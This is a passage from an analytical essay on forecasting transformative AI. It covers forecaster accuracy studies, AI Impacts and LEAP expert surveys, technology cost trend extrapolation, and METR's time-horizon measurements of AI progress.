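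The formula assumes a constant risk, but a forecaster may have good reasons to expect the risk to change. Karnofsky's probabilities for transformative AI, taken as 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100, imply a chance of about 2.4% a year between 2036 and 2060 and about 1% a year after that. This drop is coherent, because if such AI has not arrived by 2060, the obstacles are probably greater than people thought. Converting the forecast to yearly rates lets others see and question the assumption that the chance falls.

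The nuclear specialists have scored better than the others on nuclear war so far, because they thought it less likely and it has not happened. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score on the ten- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A record from quiet years favours people who thought disaster unlikely, even if they were only lucky. Likewise, each year without economic transformation improves the sceptics' scores.

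### Why expertise helped with bombs but not with borders

The journal published three replies from specialists in international politics. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, summarises Daniel Treisman's explanation that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that outsiders see them too. Building a bomb has well-defined requirements, while borders change for many different local reasons.

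Etel Solingen suggested that the non-specialists had relied too much on one theory, that a state with dangerous neighbours and the necessary technology will eventually want its own bomb. The specialists also considered domestic politics and the force of sanctions. Tetlock and colleagues checked this against eight countries that, according to the theory, were likely to build a bomb but did not. The non-specialists gave higher probabilities than the specialists for six of them, including 14% rather than 6% for Saudi Arabia. The specialists gave higher probabilities for Germany, by one percentage point, and for Iran, at 52% rather than 46%.

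Poast writes in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to develop a nuclear weapon, and that border disputes require less technical knowledge. He is impressed that forecasters classified over 90% of cases correctly in both subjects, but always predicting no change would have been right 92% of the time on nuclear weapons and 85% on borders.

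Poast's more serious objection is that a good theory gives conditional forecasts, which a yes-or-no question can't capture. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to violence on a scale not seen since 1945, assuming that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers stayed at peace with each other. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". It would be fairer to call it untested, since its condition was never met. Amodei's forecast of a compressed century in biology is also conditional.

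Tetlock and his co-authors accept that one success in two subjects could be a fluke. They suggest that both sides of the debate commit to numerical predictions before the next study. For forecasts beyond five years, sceptics might predict that specialists will have no advantage, give or take 0.1 standard deviations, while optimists might predict an advantage of 0.2, give or take 0.15. The nuclear specialists' advantage was 0.4, which misses the sceptics' prediction by four times their margin and the optimists' by 1.3 times theirs.

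### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that participants forecast alone and in teams over four months, and could win prizes for explanations that helped others forecast better. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages effort, but it also rewards people for sharing the others' mistakes.

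The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. The experts' median date for "advanced AI" was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game.

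Four months of discussion did not close the gap. The spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI fell by 38%, but the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%. Only nine AI specialists answered that question, so one or two people could have caused that increase.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The difference between the near and distant forecasts has a more charitable explanation. People who agree about next year's AI can honestly disagree about what follows, and four months of argument gave the participants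 no new evidence about that.

Some forecasters also contradicted themselves. In a survey after the tournament, the AI specialists' median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year was 15% by 2070 but only 5% by 2100. The probability by 2100 should be at least as high, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 3.8% to 3%.

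By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate on these, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that they made different mistakes.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
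| Average probability given to the observed progress on that and three AI tests | 9.7% | 24.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. A general tendency to expect rapid progress in one's own field would explain this pattern, so the experts' better AI forecasts are not clear evidence that they understood AI better. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat forecasts that assumed no change or a continuation of the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.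 It may have beaten the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

The correlations between participants' accuracy so far and their estimates of risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Near-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, which the organisers had hoped it would. This is weak evidence either way, since few of the 38 questions concerned AI. More questions come due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI specialists 9%.

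### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute measures this with ForecastBench, which draws its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had earlier projected parity for November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

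In October Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for standard language models. On this scale 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for answering 50% to every question. A score of 68.9 equals a Brier score of about 0.10.

The comparison with superforecasters is indirect. They last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the latest models have answered entirely different ones, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute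 accepts the objection.

Scores on market questions need particular care because entrants can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that by August, after allowing for the number of entrants, none had clearly beaten the price it was given, and 442 had done worse. A program that only copied the price would therefore have outscored most of its rivals.

Contests on the forecasting site Metaculus compare people and AI more directly. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time in September 2026, and that others came second and fifth. The human entrants may not have been the world's best. Over the summer, ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, but by too little for Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer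 2026 Results*, to count it as a real difference. The professionals had won clearly a year earlier.

### From months to decades

All these AI results are for short horizons. The Metaculus cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly those with the nearest dates. Superforecasters' known advantage is also limited to short horizons. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This eight-month gain is valuable to an intelligence agency but small compared with 25 years.

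Some short-range forecasting skills are of little use over decades. Over a few months most things stay as they are, so starting from the base rate and adjusting slightly works well. Following the news closely also helps over months, but is of little use for 2050, which will depend on events that haven't happened yet. Long-range forecasters also lack quick feedback, and someone who forecasts 25 years ahead may get one or two results in a career.

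The usual approach of starting from base rates may work especially badly for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, which it now seems to have done. The post suggests that reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from making models larger, may work better for AI than starting from base rates. It also suggests that the misses may amount to one repeated mistake, in which case forecasters won't necessarily keep underestimating AI. The record so far fits both explanations, though they have opposite implications for current forecasts.

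The 25-year study, in which the nuclear specialists led at every horizon, is still the best evidence that skill does last. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the forecasters' errors and extended them. On these extended curves, the nuclear specialists would still beat always answering 50% after a century, while forecasts about borders would become no better than that soon after 50 years. But each curve is fitted to only three horizons, and the nuclear specialists' lead was in a subject they had studied for years. Their lead is weak evidence about whether someone who is good at forecasting elections or share prices can forecast transformative AI.

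AI systems might make it possible to test long-range forecasting skill without waiting years for the results. Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. Unlike a person making a hindcast, the AI would not know what happened next. However, it is hard to ensure that no such knowledge remains. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust published claims that AI beats superforecasters. Those claims come from tests on questions whose answers already existed, and many of the researchers admit that information about the outcomes leaked in.

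## What surveys of experts show

Nobody has found a reliable way to identify people who forecast AI well over decades, so those who want a date usually ask many people who know the technology. The research group AI Impacts has run the largest such surveys, questioning AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042 and in every occupation by 2098.

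### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They found email addresses for 92% of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. After several reminders, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

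AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They are also told to think about feasibility rather than adoption, so their answers forecast what machines will be able to do.

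Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each respondent's three points and average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

This average doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In 2023 it was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027. That could mean that every respondent thought it 10% likely, or that one in ten was certain of it and the rest ruled it out. The individual curves varied widely. Every gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view of someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never reach that level.

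| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Portfolio describes the change since 2016 as a fall in the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence from 45 years to 18. Eight of those 27 years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 are due to researchers revising their forecasts. Most of that revision happened between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

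Their forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecast for all tasks moved 14 years earlier, yet their forecasts for 15 of the 18 individual tasks they had been asked about in 2016 moved later. Many respondents may have answered the question about all tasks from a general impression of how AI was going, without working through what machines would have to learn. This seems more likely than respondents holding both views consistently, for example by expecting slow progress now and rapid progress later.

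### Two questions that should have the same answer

Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do every job. Experts should therefore expect machines to be able to do all jobs at about the same time as all tasks, or earlier. In every survey, however, their forecast for all jobs has been more than fifty years later than their forecast for all tasks.

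Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they point to two differences in the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking of a hard case may have led them to give a later date. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which would make their dates earlier.

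A smaller change of wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half the respondents how many years it will take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asks the others for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, answers to the first version put high-level machine intelligence in 2040, and answers to the second put it in 2057. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

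Wording affects other groups at least as much. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates of the risk that AI poses to human survival were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events.

A larger sample can't correct this, because averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not the effect of a wording that shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The surveys are better evidence of how opinion has changed, since AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. Between 2022 and 2024 the dates for tasks and for occupations both moved earlier. Even the longer of the forecasts from the two versions in 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

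Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, it would need another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, or 2042. This is close to the direct answers, but each person's projection covers only one area, and reaching human level in the median area is a much weaker condition than reaching it in all of them.

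### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 respondents gave even odds that AI would translate languages better than people by 2024, write good high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots were writing such essays by 2023. The truck forecast is harder to judge, because Aurora began carrying freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat in May 2025 but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the truck maker's request.

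In 2023 respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that takes payments, and to download a language model and train it further, both without human help. Today's coding agents do work of this kind, so these forecasts look reasonable or slightly late. Another task was folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, which robots still do more slowly.

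AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore agree about everything existing systems had done and still disagree about whether a milestone had been reached.

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing open problem or regularly prove theorems worthy of a top journal. In the fourth survey, respondents still put the date by which AI had an even chance of solving a famous open problem at about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof holds, and if the model worked without human input as the milestone requires,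 AI reached the milestone almost thirty years before that date.

Besides that proof, mathematicians still have to check 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October from the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI has warned that the others could contain errors. Even when a computer has checked a proof, a person must confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims, and editors must decide whether the result is interesting enough for a leading journal.

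Some experts were more surprised than others. On LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median answer to the question about a Millennium problem by 2040 was 60%, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more and another quarter put it at 30% or less. If the answer turns out to be yes, a forecast of 81% will get a Brier score of 0.04 and a forecast of 30% will get 0.49.

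### Other surveys, other definitions

LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, in which the median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

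These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it had. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) by 2050. The chance would reach 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional forecast reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But comparing LEAP's 2050 directly with AI Impacts' 2042, which has no such condition, understates the difference between the two forecasts.

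The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users when the first general AI system will be announced. To qualify, a single system must pass much the same tests of conversation, knowledge and programming as in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, and also assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The median date moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by early 2025, then back to October 2032 by July 2026. General AI therefore stayed roughly six years away over those last 18 months, even though AI test scores were exceeding most forecasts. The model car may be part of the reason, since robots have improved more slowly than language models. The group of users who answer also changes over time.

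The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI much more loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The sample is small, and some answers are odd, with about 6% saying that superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, already existed.

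| Who was asked | When | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernews' researchers | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | 2029–31 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | One system passes four tests | 2032 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation, above the 90th percentile | 2047, if before 2100 |
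| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differences in the questions asked. Forecasts from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed shifted by 56 years when the question changed from tasks to occupations. LEAP asked experts and superforecasters the same question, and their forecasts were only three years apart. The gap between experts and superforecasters was larger in the 2022 tournament, at 14 years for advanced AI.

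Differences in definition don't fully explain the different dates. High-level machine intelligence includes physical work such as wiring a house, which LEAP's AGI does not, so LEAP's date should be earlier, but it is at least eight years later. LEAP's higher standard of performance may explain some of the gap. Its question about occupations may also contribute, since it resembles the AI Impacts question to which respondents give late dates. The economists and policy researchers on LEAP's panel may also expect slower progress than AI researchers do.

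### What experts expect AI to change

Surveys ask less often about the consequences of AI, but the answers suggest that most experts expect large ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median LEAP expert expected AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century". Their forecasts for shorter periods are modest. Portfolio reports that the experts forecast that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public forecast 10%.

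LEAP also described three scenarios for 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP* said that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and gave a 28% chance to the slow one, in which AI is a useful assistant. One reader objected that this misreported the answers. LEAP had asked experts what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 20% for the rapid scenario while giving it almost no chance. The 23% is therefore a forecast of the panel's opinion in 2030, and it can't be read as the probability that AI will have transformed the world by then.

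In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median respondent also thought it about as likely as not that a modern form of Good's argument is broadly right, in which AI doing nearly all research makes progress more than ten times faster within five years. The researchers thus see transformation as the likely result of such machines, but most do not expect it to be immediate. They are less qualified to judge these effects than AI's capabilities, because the effects depend on factories, laws and the cost of experiments as well as software.

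### How much weight the surveys deserve

The strongest argument for these surveys is that they reach people who would otherwise not be heard. AI Impacts writes to every author it can find, most of whom have never made a public prediction. It found no significant relation between the dates people gave for high-level machine intelligence and their citation counts or years in the field, so a survey of eminent researchers would probably have produced similar dates.

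Between 83% and 90% of those invited did not reply to the last three surveys, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. The main concern has been that people already preoccupied with advanced AI are more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that the invitation doesn't reveal the content and that about 95% of those who answer any question finish the survey. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

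That last figure answers the criticism that respondents are mostly enthusiasts, but it also suggests that most are giving a quick guess about something they have seldom considered. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky says AI researchers do not seem to be thinking very hard about the question. He compares relying on them alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since building a technology and forecasting it are different skills. However, his own forecast relies partly on theirs. He gave the 2016 survey as one of the sources for his 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, the same date he took from the survey.

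Most of the known gaps in the sample suggest that the forecast dates are too late. People who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than others did, and they were less likely to respond. Researchers in industry were also under-represented in 2023. Portfolio adds that the leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey, so the fourth survey probably included too few of their staff. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and found that those at the leading companies were less sceptical about explosive growth than academics were.

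Including more employees of AI companies would not obviously make a survey better. They have seen models that outsiders haven't, but many also own shares whose value depends on AI being transformative. Academics have interests too, since a professor whose methods have fallen out of favour has a reason to doubt the ones that replaced them. Reporting the two groups separately would let readers see how much the overall result depends on the share of respondents from each.

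The surveys show that company heads and a few enthusiasts are not the only people who take transformative AI seriously, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular date. A reader choosing between 2042 and 2098 has to decide which question the researchers understood better, and this can't be determined from their answers. The fourth survey was also 21 months old when AI Impacts published it, and the researchers answered it before the advances in mathematics and programming of 2025 and 2026.

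## Extrapolating trends

Trend extrapolation starts from a measured quantity, such as the price of solar panels or the length of task that an AI model can complete, whereas the result of a survey depends heavily on how people understand the question. It is easy to test the method against past data. Researchers have done this thousands of times with the costs of technologies, so they have a good idea of how large the errors are.

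### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling about every year, and expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he raised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. Researchers now also use "Moore's law" for any technology whose capacity rises or cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year.

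Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the two laws can be compatible. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years, cost falls at a constant rate of about 10.6% a year, as under Moore's law. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. The choice of law also matters for policy, because under Wright's law a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it.

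In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to test how well Wright's law, Moore's law and four other rules predicted the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law not far behind, according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of these two laws predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. Knowing how wrong both are likely to be therefore matters more than choosing between them.

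### How large the errors are

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how forecast errors should grow as forecasts reach further ahead, then tested this against historical data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These ranged from transistors and solar modules to industrial chemicals and beer. For each technology, they chose a past year and, using only the data available by then, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the six most recent years and extended it up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave them 6,391 forecasts.

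In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. The shocks last, so a technology that has a bad year continues from its new, worse position and does not drift back to the old line. Let σ be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ the number of years ahead. In its simple form, the variance of the error in the logarithm of the cost is about

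σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the slope, an error whose effect grows with every year of the forecast.

If σ is 0.2 and the forecaster has ten past changes to go on, the variance five years ahead is 0.04 × (5 + 2.5) = 0.3. The standard deviation is then about 0.55, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in cost. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 40) = 2.4, and one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.7. If the trend is a fall of 10% a year, the central forecast for year twenty is about an eighth of today's cost. The range within one standard deviation runs from just over half of today's cost to about a fortieth.

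In this example, uncertainty about the slope accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the twenty-year forecast. It becomes the larger of the two sources of variance when the forecast period is longer than the historical record.

The real errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but their mean square was about twice the predicted value. Good and bad years tended to come in runs, so the shocks cancelled out less than independent shocks would. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the factors in the example to about 2 at five years and 8 at twenty.

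Their choice of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could expect. The 13 they dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that nuclear power would fail to improve. Even among the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than predicted in forecasts of more than 11 years, though few of the records were long enough to test this.

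Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules, which had fallen from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. They expected it to keep falling by about 10% a year, to roughly 15 cents in 2030, and gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Wholesale prices of Chinese modules were already around 10 cents per watt by the end of 2024.

### Trends against experts

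Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts for six energy technologies with those of models based on Moore's and Wright's laws. They checked forecasts based on information from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and their ranges were more likely to include the true cost. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. For 2030, the experts gave narrower ranges than the models.

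CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns that it covers a single period and that the energy technologies it studied were correlated. A push for clean energy could have made all six forecasts too cautious, much as one mistaken guess about the pace of AI progress spoiled several of Todd's forecasts.

Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, gave Quartz another explanation, which is that experts risk ridicule if they predict that a cost will drop by 80% in ten years, even though the cost of solar power has already fallen that fast. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

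### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known trend in AI is in time horizons, which *AI 2027* used to forecast when machines would automate coding. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, and that nobody can draw a long trend through scores on different tests. To get around this, METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person.

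METR timed people on software tasks that ranged from a second to many hours, then ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fitted a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour time horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people two hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models of the time almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes and rarely succeeded on those that took more than four hours.

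METR then plots the time horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, and the slope gives a doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new doubling-time estimates based on 228 tasks: 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table extends each trend for three years from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025 with an estimated time horizon of 320 minutes.

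| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth in three years | Time horizon in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold | 6 working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 330-fold | 11 working months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 5,300-fold | 14 working years |

The first and last forecasts differ by a factor of about 110, although both come from the same chart. Progress seems to have sped up around 2024. A line through all the data therefore averages a slow period with a fast one, and extending a line from 2024 means assuming that the fast pace will continue. The longer record is less noisy but may reflect conditions that have ended. METR gives no margin of error for the trend since 2024.

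The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Replacing that set changed the three-year forecast by a factor of about five.

Some of the acceleration may come from using the time people take as the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the same 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimated a time horizon of about five minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. Models thus passed through most of this easier range early in the period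 used to calculate the 89-day figure.

Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), was more reassuring about the slope. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling times by less than 10%, although the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

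### METR's longest measurements

METR has repeatedly warned that its estimates for the newest models are unreliable. Its January set included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and had estimated the times for the rest. The set also had few tasks that the newest models could not do, which makes the limit of their ability hard to measure. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from five to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May METR added that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

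METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

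### Ceilings and changes of slope

Most growth eventually slows as it approaches a limit, but the slowdown is hard to see in advance. On the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at 90% of its original rate, and ordinary noise in the data could hide the difference. Gambhir (2021) lists material shortages and physical limits on efficiency among the factors that could stop energy costs from falling as they have in the past.

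When one measure of a technology reaches a limit, others can keep improving. Processor clock speeds rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then stalled because faster chips overheated, but the number of transistors kept growing. Kurzweil has such cases in mind when he expects a new technology to take over from each one that levels off. That doesn't always happen, and airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

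Trends can also speed up. The cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen to about $7 million by late 2007. Extending the trend since 2001 would have given about $3 million for late 2009, but new machines brought the cost down to about $70,000, so the forecast would have been more than forty times too high. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies generally have larger yearly shocks, and DNA sequencing had both the fastest improvement and the largest shocks of the 53 technologies they studied. Time horizons have grown faster than DNA sequencing improved, even on the 196-day trend, so AI forecasts will probably have larger errors than those Farmer and Lafond measured.

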